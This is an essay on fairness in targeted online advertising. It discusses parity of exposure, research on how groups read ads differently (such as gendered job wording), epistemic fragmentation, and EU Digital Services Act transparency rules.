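Suppose the agency bids 2.00 in Meta's auction and its ad has a quality score of 0.01. If the platform estimates click rates of 2% for women and 3.5% for men, the ad is worth 0.05 when shown to a woman and 0.08 when shown to a man. The ad then beats a rival worth 0.06 for space on men's screens but loses to it on women's, even though women and men who understood the ad were equally likely to click on it.

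A platform could correct this by raising the bid until the ad reached more women, much as Meta's Variance Reduction System does. But the wording would be the same, so 40% of the women who saw it would still understand it and 2% would click. The estimated click rate would stay low, and the platform would have to keep raising the bid for as long as the ad ran, because the constraint corrects delivery without making the ad easier to understand.

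Feedback can correct a system's errors. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan and colleagues (2023) simulated a system that recommends an item according to how often each person has clicked on similar ones. In one simulation, the system initially underestimated the interest of one of two equally interested groups, but the error disappeared as it observed more clicks. In another, the system learned only from people to whom it had recommended the item. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but took much longer to improve for the other.

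The first error disappeared because clicks in that simulation revealed what people wanted. Clicks on the grants ad do not reveal this, because a woman who wants a grant but misreads the ad will not click. The platform is right that only 2% of women will click, and more data will confirm it. But it would be wrong to treat the low click rate as a sign that women do not want grants.

Women's exposure may fall only once, when the platform learns their click rate, and then stay at the lower level. It would keep falling if seeing fewer ads made women less able to understand later ones, which could happen if people learn about such grants mostly from advertising. Pagan and colleagues simulated a related process in which people lose interest in things the system does not recommend, and the two groups diverged. But they assumed that loss of interest in their model, so the result does not show that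 real audiences behave this way.

Unequal delivery can arise without any misreading, so it does not prove the loop exists. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an ad for careers in science and technology that the advertiser intended for women and men equally. Fewer women saw it, because young women are a prized audience and cost more to reach. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click it on almost all the platforms tested. If misreading had caused the skew, they should have been less likely to click.

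Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether the algorithm had learned local prejudices. They compared delivery across countries with World Bank figures on women's education and employment and on general gender inequality, and found no relationship. Misreading and price can produce the same delivery figures, so an auditor would have to study an ad's readers to find out whether a group is misreading it.

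### Withholding a concept from everyone

Parity of exposure also holds when nobody sees an ad. Suppose the group Carmita Wood turned to in 1975 had been able to advertise its speak-out on sexual harassment online, and the platform had accepted the ad but shown it to no one. The exposure rate would have been 0% for both women and men. Equality of opportunity would have held too, since the ad would have reached none of the likely clickers of either sex.

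Understanding would also have been equal, because nobody would have learned the concept from the ad, but the loss would have fallen mainly on women. Carmita Wood needed the term to explain to an official why she had left her job. The professor may have lacked it too, but that did not harm him and probably helped him. Counting how many people in each group understood the ad would not reveal this injustice, and neither does counting impressions.

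Quaresmini and colleagues argue that a platform can satisfy parity and still cause deprivation, for example by withholding key concepts from all groups. But a platform has withheld nothing if no advertiser has offered it an ad about those concepts, and missing the ad does little harm if people can easily learn the concept from a doctor, a union or a friend.

A different distributive rule, such as a minimum number of impressions, could also prevent this case, but it would not help the women who see the grants ad and misread it.

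### Does wider delivery help?

Showing an ad to more people may achieve little if the difficulty is understanding. Edenberg and Wood (2023) raise this doubt about the Variance Reduction System in *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that extending delivery to people who are unlikely to engage with an ad may make Meta's algorithm less useful without doing much to reduce discrimination.

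Edenberg and Wood think the problem starts with stereotypes and with who already holds which jobs. They cite a test in which Facebook delivered software engineering job ads for Netflix and Nvidia to the same target audience. Women made up a larger share of those who saw the Netflix ad. They held 35% of technical jobs at Netflix and made up 19% of all employees at Nvidia. Edenberg and Wood suggest that platforms warn advertisers about likely skews, explain the causes, and help them choose words or images that appeal to a wider audience.

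This is a good reason to improve the ad as well as its delivery, but delivery still matters because nobody can understand an ad they never see. If 40% of the women who see the grants ad understand it, showing it to another 100 women means that about 40 more understand it and can now apply, though this is fewer than among 100 men.

The algorithm sometimes leaves out people who might well engage with an ad. When other advertisers drive up the price of reaching women, the platform will pass over some women who are more likely to click than the men it chooses. Lambrecht and Tucker's results fit this pattern. There is more reason to doubt that wider exposure would help when the platform has left people out because they rarely click, but even then it matters why they don't. Showing the ad to more of them will achieve little if they have understood it and do not want what it offers, but a clearer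 version might change their response if they have misread it.

The tools that Edenberg and Wood propose would also need testing. They suggest that an algorithm could predict which text or image would increase engagement among disadvantaged groups, but an image can attract clicks without making the offer any clearer. The agency would need to ask some readers what they thought it was offering, and to whom.

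Better wording and wider delivery also make each other more valuable. If better wording raises the share of women who understand the ad from 40% to 70%, 30 more women understand it when the platform shows it to 100 women, and 120 more when it shows it to 400.

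## How the same ad is read differently by different groups

The comprehension rates in the grants example, 40% for women and 70% for men, were assumptions, and measured rates are scarce. Quaresmini and colleagues had no comparable online dataset with the measures they needed, so they used surveys about AIDS advertising from 1986 and 1987. Researchers have more often measured whether people like an ad, click on it or apply for the job, none of which is the same as understanding it. But when an experiment changes an ad's content and keeps the audience the same, any difference in response must come from the content.

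A billboard can do harm without unequal delivery, since everyone who walks past can see it. Quaresmini and colleagues cite a Dutch billboard for Sony's white PlayStation Portable that paired the slogan "White is coming" with racialised imagery. Critics called it racist and Sony withdrew it. Showing it to equal shares of Black and white people would not have addressed their objection. Most ads are less blatant, and the harder cases are those in which one group reacts differently and nobody complains.

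### Masculine and feminine words

In *Evidence that gendered wording in job advertisements exists and sustains gender inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay wrote a masculine and a feminine version of ads for six jobs. The nurse ad offered "superior medical treatment" in the masculine version and care "sympathetic to the needs of our patients" in the feminine one. In the first experiment, 43 psychology students guessed that women made up 43% of the staff in the jobs with masculine wording and 49% in those with feminine wording.

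In the second, 63 women and 33 men rated the jobs' appeal from 1 to 7. Women gave the masculine ads an average of 4.16 and the feminine ads 4.50. Men rated the masculine ads higher, at 4.61 compared with 4.22, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the third, 118 women each read one of two job ads for an estate agent. The masculine version averaged 3.86 and the feminine version 4.34, a gap of about four-tenths of a standard deviation.

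After each ad in the first two experiments, the researchers asked the students what had affected their impressions, and nobody mentioned the wording. This fits the case of the woman who feels put off by the engineering ad, doesn't know why and concludes that she has the wrong temperament. It doesn't prove that the students lacked the concept of gendered wording, since people can know about an influence and still not notice when it affects them.

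The students were not looking for these jobs, and the test ads were much more heavily gendered than real ones. Gaucher and colleagues also counted words in 493 ads from Canadian job sites. In ads for male-dominated occupations, such as plumber and programmer, 0.97% of the words were on their masculine list, compared with 0.70% in ads for female-dominated ones. In the masculine test ads, the figure was 8.4%.

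Studies of real job seekers have found much smaller effects. Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, analysed a North American recruiting platform. According to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*, they scored the wording of nearly 300,000 postings and followed more than 485,000 job seekers who viewed them. Women were slightly more likely to respond to feminine wording. The difference was statistically significant, as even a tiny difference can be in a sample this large, but it was too small to matter to an employer.

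Castilla and Rho then ran an experiment, described in WIA Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023). They randomly assigned 2,500 job seekers to a masculine, feminine or neutral version of one posting, with a male recruiter, a female recruiter or one of unstated gender. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a statistically significant effect on women's likelihood of applying. They had not expected this result, and concluded that employers achieve little by merely tweaking the language of their ads.

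These results are compatible with the laboratory ones, because a small shift in how appealing a job seems may not change whether someone applies when pay, location and duties matter more. But the results make it unlikely that a few masculine words in an ordinary job ad could produce a gap as wide as 40% against 70%. The engineering firm's ad, which demands a dominant, fiercely competitive recruit, is closer to the test ads than to most real job ads.

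### When a word carries news about the employer

Job titles signal gender more clearly in Spanish and German, which traditionally use the masculine form for everyone. For *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) worked with Get on Board, a Latin American tech job site. Over seven months in 2020, the site randomly assigned all 2,535 ads it received either to its usual editing or to a rewrite in gender-neutral language, in which "ingeniero" (a male engineer) became "ingeniera/o". Few field studies hold exposure so nearly equal, because the site does not personalise its search results and a woman and a man who entered the same search at the same moment saw the same ads.

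Overall, the rewriting had no detectable effect on women's share of applicants, with an estimated fall of 0.1 percentage points and a standard error of 0.7. But the effect depended on how many ads with similar job titles, posted within three days of the ad, had also been rewritten. Where only about a fifth had, neutral language raised women's share by 3.7 points, from a base of 14.6%. Where more had, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

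A second experiment helps explain why. Del Carpio and Fujiwara showed women who had trained for technology jobs two fictional ads each and asked what they believed about the employers. The women thought firms using neutral language were more likely to have an inclusive culture, support work-life balance, and employ more women. The effects were larger when a woman had just seen an ad in the other style. The wording did not change whether the women thought they met the requirements, which were clear in both versions.

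This comes closer to measuring uptake than counting applications does, because it records what readers took the ad to mean. It also shows that the meaning depends partly on context. If every employer adopted "ingeniera/o", a woman could learn little about any one employer from it. And if a platform showed two groups the same ad at the same rate but surrounded it with different ads for each group, the groups might read it differently. An auditor checking for parity of exposure would not notice this difference, because parity of exposure is assessed for each ad separately.

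Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, tested a still smaller change on a German job platform, adding three characters to job titles so that "Entwickler" (developer) became "Entwickler:in", which covers women and men. Across 1,898 ads, the change had no overall effect. In business and management, however, it brought about 2.4 more applications from women per ad, on a base of 4.9. It had no clear effect in marketing and sales, where women already hold about half the jobs, or in information technology as a whole, where they hold about 16%.

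The researchers suggest that a title changes minds only where readers are unsure what to expect. Women may already think well enough of marketing employers, and may not be convinced by three characters in a software company's job title. In support, the researchers report that the new titles seemed to attract more women to technology jobs at companies outside the technology industry, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they looked for it after their planned analysis. The business result is firmer because they had planned to examine the categories separately, though it too falls short of the threshold without their statistical controls.

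Women who respond to such titles may well be reading them correctly. Gorny and colleagues asked 178 people with hiring experience to design a job ad, with a bonus that depended on attracting an applicant. Those who supported gender equality were more likely to choose the inclusive title, and this mattered more than whether they thought the title would work. A woman who takes the title as a sign of a welcoming employer therefore has some evidence for it. Women and men can also respond differently because they care about different things, even when both understand the ad.

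### Why am I seeing this?

People also draw conclusions about themselves from being shown an ad. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied ads targeted at people based on their past behaviour online. People who knew an ad was targeted this way treated it as a label for themselves. Someone shown an ad for an environmentally friendly product might come to see herself as more environmentally conscious and become more likely to buy the product. This happened only if the label plausibly fitted her past behaviour. The same ad had no such effect on people who did not think it was targeted at them.

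People respond less favorably to a label based on sex or race. *Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting* (Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia, 2025) reports 14 experiments with 9,399 participants and two tests on Facebook that reached 513,151 people. In one experiment, 576 people saw the same ad for an alcoholic seltzer and imagined clicking "Why am I seeing this ad?" Those who learned that the company had chosen them because of their gender, age or race rated its strategy 5.67 out of 9 for fairness, while those who learned that they were seeing the ad as members of the general public rated it 6.85.

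The explanation also affected what people chose. In a similar experiment with a McDonald's ad, 778 people entered a draw for either a $100 McDonald's gift card or a $50 Amazon one. Of those who thought McDonald's had targeted them by demographic group, 24.4% chose the McDonald's card, compared with 31.3% of the rest.

An ad's picture alone can lead readers to suspect targeting, whether or not the ad was targeted. Participants rated a bank's ad 6.49 for fairness when it pictured people of only one race, and 7.57 when it pictured people of several. Even if a platform showed the single-race ad to equal shares of every group, readers might still conclude that the bank wanted only some of those groups.

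The experiments provide much less evidence on whether groups differ in this reaction. In exploratory analyses, Shaddy and colleagues found that women and men responded alike in 13 of the 14 experiments, but they had too few participants to compare other groups reliably. When Black participants were told that Toyota was advertising a car mainly through media popular with Black audiences, they rated this about one point less fair than a general campaign. The difference was about the same in the other experiments. If all groups dislike being singled out, unequal harm would have to come from advertisers singling out some groups more often.

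The Facebook tests measured real clicks. In the first, women aged 21 to 44 saw one of two ads for the seltzer. One ad addressed them as women and described the drink as "for women", and 0.86% of the women who saw it clicked, compared with 1.39% for the plain version. In the second test, the figures were 0.74% and 0.93%. For a vitamin drink with ingredients common in women's supplements, both versions had a click rate of 0.68%. Women seemed to object to the label when it had no obvious connection to the product.

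Facebook does not fully randomise such tests, because its algorithm still decides who sees each version, and it may have shown the two versions to different kinds of women. The researchers reply that this could explain the results only if it distorted them for one drink and not the other. That is possible, since the algorithm handles each ad separately, but the experiments off the platform support the same conclusion. It is still unknown how the women understood the ads, and a woman who ignored the seltzer "for women" may have understood what the company thought of her.

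### Equal numbers of ads, unequal offers

Two groups can also see the same number of job or college ads but get offers of different value. Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique (2025), in *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior*, analysed about 158,000 job ads in India and 6.45 million applications. About 8% of the ads stated a preference for one sex. Jobs whose ads showed a preference for women, stated or implied, paid less but attracted more female applicants. Gendered language accounted for up to 17% of the wage gap between the jobs that women and men applied for. The data are observational, so the wording may partly reflect real features of the jobs that some women wanted, such as flexible hours.

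If a platform showed women mostly one kind of job ad and men mostly another, an auditor who counted all job ads together would find nothing wrong. Something similar has happened with education ads. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired ads for real US for-profit colleges with ads for public ones and ran them on Meta's platforms. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to a higher proportion of Black users than the public colleges' ads. Many for-profit colleges have a poor record of graduating students and getting them into jobs that repay the cost.

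Suppose that Black and white users each receive 1,000 college ads, but 700 of those shown to Black users are for a college where few students graduate, compared with 300 of those shown to white users. An auditor who counts all college ads together would find no difference between the groups. She would find one if she applied parity of exposure to each college separately, so this is a distributive failure that a finer distributive rule can catch. She can tell that the platform is steering the groups toward different colleges without knowing which college is better, but she needs to know that to say which group is worse off.

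Even that finer rule would leave readers to judge the offers. College ads tend to look alike, with smiling students and a promise about careers. A teenager whose parents have degrees may know to ask how many students graduate and what they owe when they leave. Another teenager may not know how much colleges differ. If both see both ads, they have had equal exposure, but only the first knows how to tell the offers apart.

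### Repetition and narrow framing

Parity of exposure depends on whether someone has seen an ad, not how often. If a platform shows an ad for an online attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) clinic to 10% of women and 10% of men, it satisfies the rule even if each of those women sees the ad twelve times and each of those men sees it twice. A rule based on the number of impressions would prohibit this difference, but it would still allow the platform to show everybody the ad twelve times.

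Repetition can affect belief as well as attention. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. People judged repeated statements more likely to be true, and the second showing increased belief the most. Unlike with trivia, people reading an ad know that the advertiser wants something from them. But the result suggests that a limit of ten showings per person, for example, might come too late to prevent most of the effect.

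The ADHD clinic's ad might be a checklist of experiences such as losing your keys, putting off dull tasks, and finding it hard to sit through meetings. These are very common, and a diagnosis depends on much more, including how long the problems have lasted and how much they disrupt someone's life. Quaresmini and colleagues use such ads to illustrate distortion. They argue that people who see these checklists repeatedly may stretch the concept of ADHD too far or misclassify themselves.

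At least part of the evidence behind this example comes from ordinary posts, not ads. Karasavva and colleagues (2025), in *A double-edged hashtag*, examined the 100 most popular TikTok videos about ADHD. Clinical psychologists judged that fewer than half of the videos' claims about symptoms matched the accepted diagnostic criteria. Misleading checklists therefore circulate widely, but the people who post them are not usually advertisers, and viewers may trust them more than they would trust a clinic with something to sell. However, an advertiser can pay to show someone the same message repeatedly. Finding out which of these differences matters more would require a study of the ads themselves.

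The checklist can also help some readers. A woman who has struggled since childhood and never considered ADHD may recognise herself in it and seek an assessment, much as Carmita Wood recognised her own experience in other women's stories. The same ad may mislead someone who is merely tired.

A frame can also be too narrow. Quaresmini and colleagues point out that campaigns about preventing Alzheimer's disease often target older people. Younger people with early-onset Alzheimer's may see few of these ads and fail to connect their symptoms with the care available. Wider delivery would only partly help, because the ads may still seem to be about someone else. If every ad pictures a grandparent, a woman of 45 who is losing her memory could see one daily, think it was about her mother, and not realize that the word "Alzheimer's", which she already knows, could apply to her.

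### One campaign, many ads

Parity of exposure is simplest when everyone who sees an ad sees the same version. Generative AI has made this less common. Meta and Google offer advertisers tools that produce alternative headlines and images from one original, and their systems can choose who sees each version. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta aimed to let companies create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026.

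Suppose an employer uses such a tool to advertise one vacancy. One version stresses pay and promotion, and the other flexible hours. The platform shows the campaign to 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and gives each person the version that he or she seems likelier to click:

| | Pay and promotion | Flexible hours | Whole campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Men | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

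If the audience contains equal numbers of women and men, the campaign satisfies parity of exposure, which guarantees only that the same share of each group saw some version of the ad. But four times as many men as women have learned that the job pays well. This can happen without anyone intending it. If women have clicked more often on ads about flexible hours in the past, a system optimized for clicks will tend to show them more of those ads.

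Applying parity to each version would stop the sorting, with 5,000 women and 5,000 men seeing each. But it would also rule out versions that help. If an agency writes its grants ad in Spanish and English, showing each version equally across ethnic groups would mean showing the Spanish one to many people who cannot read it. Whether a difference between versions helps or harms depends on what the versions contain.

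Making many versions of an ad also makes bias harder to detect statistically. If the tool makes 500 versions for those 20,000 people, each version reaches only 40. Even if the platform assigned them at random, more than a quarter of the versions would have a split between women and men of 60 to 40 or worse, so an auditor looking at one version could not tell bias from chance. The settlement over Meta's housing ads set targets only for ads with at least 300 impressions, so if each version counted as a separate ad, the targets would not apply to any of them.

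An auditor could instead group the versions by what they tell people. For example, she might sort all 500 by whether they state the salary, then compare how many women and how many men saw a version that did. A simpler rule would require every version of a job ad to include the salary and main duties, whatever else the tool changed. This would still allow translation and different pictures. It would not ensure that people noticed the salary or knew whether it was a good one, but it would prevent the platform from giving that information to only one group.

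### Testing an ad on its readers

Advertisers are not very good at predicting how people will react to an ad. Shaddy and colleagues surveyed 164 business students, many of whom will presumably make targeting decisions, and found that they did not share the public's view that demographic targeting is unfair. The hiring experts surveyed by Gorny and colleagues expected the inclusive German job titles to deter men, but in the field experiment men applied as often as before. Some employers may therefore be avoiding inclusive titles, which cost almost nothing to adopt, because they fear losing male applicants.

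Some proposed tools would help advertisers predict who will see an ad but not how those people will read it. *Increasing Fairness in Targeted Advertising* (Eren, Hondrich and colleagues, 2021) suggests that platforms show employers the likely gender, age and ethnicity of an ad's audience before it runs. An engineering firm could learn from this that its ad would reach too few women, but not that the women it did reach would scroll past.

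To find that out, the firm would have to ask women and men about the ad. It could randomly show each person one of several versions, then ask what the job involves, who could apply and what sort of workplace they imagine. Whoever scores the answers should not know which group a reader belongs to. The test is better run outside the advertising platform, where an algorithm might send the versions to different kinds of people, as in the seltzer tests.

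A small test can detect a large gap in how well two groups understand an ad. If 40 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men understood it, the true gap would probably lie between 17 and 43 percentage points. To detect a gap of three points reliably, an advertiser might need more than 4,000 readers in each group. Small employers could not afford a test that large, and it would hardly be worthwhile for a single vacancy. A platform or public agency that uses the same template thousands of times is better able to pay for it.

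If the test reveals a problem, the advertiser can replace plainly masculine words with fairly neutral ones instead of adding feminine ones, as an article from the Rotman School of Management describes. Gaucher and colleagues give a reason to prefer this approach. Feminine wording might attract more women, but it might also lead employers to expect warmth from them and to mark down assertive women at the interview as not nice enough.

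Writing a separate version of an ad for each group carries the greatest risk of stereotyping. Somebody has to decide what women or Black customers supposedly want, and an AI tool trained on past clicks may reproduce old assumptions. People notice these assumptions. Shaddy and colleagues told participants about a plan to advertise bandages directly to Black customers. When the bandages came in patterns meant to suit Black customers' preferences, participants rated the plan less fair than advertising to everyone (6.24 versus 6.99). When the bandages matched darker skin tones, the two plans scored almost the same. That experiment gave weak statistical evidence that the reason for the targeting made a difference, but a larger one about snacks for women gave clearer support.

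Good intentions may not protect an advertiser from this reaction. In a supplementary study, Shaddy and colleagues asked about low-interest student loans, which might benefit recipients. Respondents rated advertising the loans to everyone 7.13 for fairness and advertising them to one race 3.28. A lender that wrote a special ad to reach students its ordinary ads had missed could therefore seem discriminatory to those students and to everyone else.

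An advertiser can often avoid the problem by describing the reader's situation instead of her group. The grants agency's question, "Do you sell things you make at home?", doesn't mention women or assume anything about their tastes, and it would also reach a man who repairs furniture in his garage. The agency should still test the question on different groups of women, because one that works for women who sell cakes may not reach those who clean offices or mind children. An average for all women could hide this difference.

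## Why people who are shown different ads cannot compare them

An advertiser who tests an ad on several groups can compare their responses, but the people who see the ad online usually can't, because they don't know what the platform has shown anyone else. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) contrast a newspaper's print and online editions. Everyone who buys the printed paper sees the same ads and knows that other readers do too. Two people reading the same article online may see different ads, and neither can tell which ads the other sees.

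A person's personal context consists of the content she sees and facts about her, such as where she lives and what interests her. Epistemic fragmentation is the state in which people have little or no access to one another's personal contexts. Milano and Prunkl, who develop the idea, compare a seminar room with YouTube. People at a seminar hear the same talk and can see who else is hearing it. Someone watching a video YouTube recommended doesn't know who else received the recommendation or what YouTube offered other people instead.

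Fragmentation differs from a filter bubble, in which a system mostly shows people views like their own. A woman could see a wide variety of ads and still not know what her neighbour sees. Even if platforms protected users' privacy by no longer tracking them across other websites, users would still not know which ads others see.

Regulators have long relied on complaints about ads, which tend to come from people the ads were unlikely to fool. A financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report a fashion ad that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. If a platform shows the first ad only to people in debt and the second only to teenagers, the adviser and the teacher never see them. A car ad built on a sexist stereotype could go only to people who share the stereotype and see nothing to complain about.

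### The person who sees only low-paid jobs

Suppose a platform shows a woman only ads for low-paid jobs. She may never ask why. If she does, she cannot tell from her own feed whether everyone sees the same jobs. Her feed could look the same whether local employers pay badly, the platform is responding to her past clicks, or the platform is treating her differently because she is a woman.

Milano and Prunkl argue that isolation can do damage at three stages. The first is forming a concept, which often requires people to find a pattern in separate experiences, as Carmita Wood's group did. Platforms can make this harder by sorting users into software-generated categories that have no ordinary name. If a platform showed expensive loans to people who play games on their phones late at night, those people would share a complaint but have no reason to think of themselves as a group.

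The second stage is collective adoption, when a concept that some people have worked out spreads to everyone else. Milano and Prunkl note that platforms screen ads and posts using categories that users have little power to change. People who have identified a new kind of harmful ad must therefore persuade moderators and regulators who may never have encountered it.

The third stage is applying a concept to oneself. The woman may know that sex discrimination exists without realising that it explains the jobs she sees. If an employer says that she lacks a certain qualification, she may accept this plausible explanation, even though statistics would show that the employer's policy unfairly excludes women. In *Sex Education*, Aimee's friends notice a change in her and ask about it, which eventually leads her to recognise that she was assaulted. Friends are much less likely to notice that someone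 hasn't been shown a job ad.

Another of Milano and Prunkl's examples is less convincing. Girls may know that pictures on Instagram are posed and filtered, yet feel worse about their own bodies after seeing many of them. Milano and Prunkl treat this as a failure to apply what the girls know. But they also say that schools often discuss the subject, so isolation may have little to do with the harm, and pictures can hurt even girls who understand them.

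In the best-known cases, researchers noticed the problem before the people affected did. One team found that Google showed fewer ads for high-paying jobs to users whose settings listed their gender as female. Another found that an American healthcare algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, partly because it used past spending as a measure of need. The patients did not know an algorithm was assessing them. These cases fit the argument, but they cannot show how often recipients notice unfair treatment, because someone who notices and tells only a friend will not appear in the research literature.

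### What parity leaves hidden

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are looking for work. A platform has one ad for a well-paid job and another for a low-paid job, and it shows each ad to 500 women and 500 men, so both ads satisfy parity of exposure. The totals for each ad would be the same whether the platform showed both ads to the same 500 women and neither to the rest, or showed 500 women only the ad for the well-paid job and the other 500 only the ad for the low-paid one.

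In the second case, 500 women see only the low-paid job. If the platform treats men the same way, women as a group are no worse off than men, but these 500 women cannot know that. Parity concerns totals, which no recipient can observe. Each woman's screen would look the same if the platform had shown the well-paid job only to men.

If the platform complies with the rule, this ignorance probably does little harm for the traits the rule covers. A woman who suspects sex discrimination in exposure would be wrong, because the rule would have removed it, and a regulator could publish the totals so that she could check. But the platform may have chosen those 500 women because they live in poor neighbourhoods, which the rule does not cover. Equal totals for women and men would not reveal this, and the women could not easily discover what they had in common.

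### Can people find out in other ways?

Some fragmentation is worth keeping because, as Milano and Prunkl note, anonymity can let people explore ideas without fear of the consequences. A woman reading about how to leave a violent husband, for example, has good reason to hide her ads from him. Any remedy should therefore reveal what platforms show to different groups without exposing what a particular person sees.

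People also talk to one another outside the platform, and the internet has made it easier for members of marginalised groups to meet. Whether talking helps depends on the harm. If a platform keeps showing a new mother ads for diet pills, she can mention it to other new mothers, who may recognise the experience at once. But if the harm is that the platform never showed her a particular ad, she cannot describe that ad to them.

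Conversation is also a poor way to detect a statistical difference. Suppose a platform shows an engineering vacancy to 10% of men and 5% of women. If one woman and one man compare notes, there is a more than 85% chance that neither has seen it. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, they would need to ask more than 400 women and 400 men, which is feasible for a union but not for a group of friends.

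Experts can make some of these comparisons for everyone else. The Dutch and French rulings on Facebook's job ads followed tests by a campaign group, and did not depend on women noticing which vacancies were missing from their feeds. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority has used automated profiles that pose as children to see which ads a child would get. Differences hidden by fragmentation can therefore still be discovered, but only if someone has the money and data to investigate.

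Auditors must also decide which groups to compare and what to count as harmful. The British regulator knew to look for gambling ads because people had already agreed that children should not see them. Milano and colleagues point out that ideas about harmful advertising change as public awareness grows. An auditor with a list of recognised harms may miss one that the people affected are only beginning to describe.

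### A new injustice or an obstacle to finding old ones?

Milano and Prunkl call fragmentation a new source of hermeneutical injustice. The woman who sees only low-paid jobs does not fit this description easily. She has the concept of sex discrimination but lacks information about the jobs that men see. Milano and Prunkl accept that the concept is available to her, but argue that isolation prevents her from applying it.

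Fragmentation also affects people who are not marginalised, since a rich man cannot see his neighbour's ads either. As Clanchy (2023) notes in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, Fricker counts a gap in understanding as a hermeneutical injustice only if it results from the marginalisation of a group to which the person belongs, but fragmentation results from the way platforms personalise content. Milano and Prunkl reply that fragmentation does the most damage to groups that already suffer the most algorithmic discrimination, because it hides that discrimination from scrutiny. This is a good reason to call its effects unjust, but it does not show that marginalisation caused the fragmentation.

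Clanchy argues that Fricker's condition cannot properly account for one of her own main examples, from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. If the condition is too strict, more cases of fragmentation might qualify.

The imaginary late-night gamers are a better example of a new injustice, since nobody has a concept for their group. But Milano and Prunkl acknowledge that people can often identify a missing concept only in retrospect, so current examples are hard to find. In documented cases, fragmentation looks more like an obstacle to discovering familiar kinds of discrimination. That obstacle is still serious, because people are unlikely to end discrimination they cannot detect.

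### Disbelieving people whose feeds differ

Stewart, Cichocki and McLeod (2022), in *A Perfect Storm for Epistemic Injustice*, argue that social media algorithms also make testimonial injustice more likely. They describe algorithmic sorting, which separates users into different information environments, partly through their own choices, and algorithmic targeting, which shows particular content to people who seem likely to engage with it or believe it.

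In one hypothetical case, a young mother, Anna, "likes" a blog about motherhood. Facebook then shows her an ad for a robot vacuum cleaner that the blogger praised, and another for a concealer to hide the circles under her eyes. She buys the concealer. Facebook shows her more blogs and jokes of the same kind, until nearly all the mothers in her feed are white, straight, thin and well-off. Mothers who don't fit that description begin to seem less like real mothers to her, and she becomes less willing to believe what they say about their lives.

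Each step is plausible, but the story is not evidence that ads have this effect. Much of the evidence that Stewart and colleagues cite concerns platforms that recommended conspiracy theories and extremist material, which are very different from ads for concealer. They acknowledge that some scholars think the effects of filter bubbles are overstated, and that social media has also helped people organise against injustice.

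A more modest version of the argument works without a filter bubble. Suppose a woman says she never sees ads for engineering jobs, and a male colleague sees them every week. If he assumes that everyone gets similar ads, he may honestly but mistakenly conclude that she hasn't been paying attention. But if he doubts her because he thinks women aren't interested in engineering, prejudice has lowered her credibility in his eyes, and he can use the difference between their feeds as an excuse for doubting her.

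### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Some remedies aim to explain targeting to the person who sees the ad. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to tell users on whose behalf an ad is shown and the main criteria used to select its audience. Platforms often provide this information in a notice that users can open from the ad.

Such notices have not worked very well. Milano and colleagues, citing a 2018 study of Facebook's explanations, conclude that the industry does not adequately explain how targeting works. They also cite research in which explanations backfired because they revealed that advertisers had used information in ways people found unacceptable. Participants in Shaddy and colleagues' experiments only imagined opening the notice, so the results do not show how many people would spot or open one in an ordinary feed.

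Even someone who opened every notice would learn only about the ads she received, because an ad that is never shown comes with no notice. The woman who was shown the low-paid jobs might read that an employer wanted to reach people aged 25 to 45 in her city. Even if true, this would not tell her what men of the same age saw. *Hidden risks*, a 2025 paper on people's difficulty in making sense of what AI systems do to them, similarly argues that explanations in general can help in some cases, but that the harm could persist even if the systems were no longer opaque.

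The Act also bans ads based on profiling with especially sensitive data, such as data about race, religion or health. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the ban applies even where data protection law would otherwise permit the processing. The ban may prevent some discrimination, but sex is not on the list of sensitive data, and the ban does not help users compare the ads they see.

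### Public ad archives

The Act, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, also requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a public archive of their ads that can be searched by several criteria. Each ad must stay there until a year after it last appeared, and the archive must not contain personal data about the people who saw the ad. These duties will soon extend to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which have until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Rijo (2026), *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

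The European Commission has had to press platforms to build usable ad archives. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was that X's ad archive was not transparent enough and was unreliable to access (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*, TikTok promised to show each ad in full, update its archive within 24 hours, and disclose the advertiser's targeting criteria. It also promised to publish how many users each ad reached, broken down by features such as gender, age group and country. MediaPost reported that TikTok had two to twelve months to make the changes, depending on the commitment.

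Totals by gender would make it much easier for outsiders to look for skewed delivery. But the European Commission's *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), a study published in October, found that the Act had so far failed to improve transparency about how well large platforms prevent harm from their advertising systems. In November, the Commission began gathering evidence for guidelines on making the archives effective.

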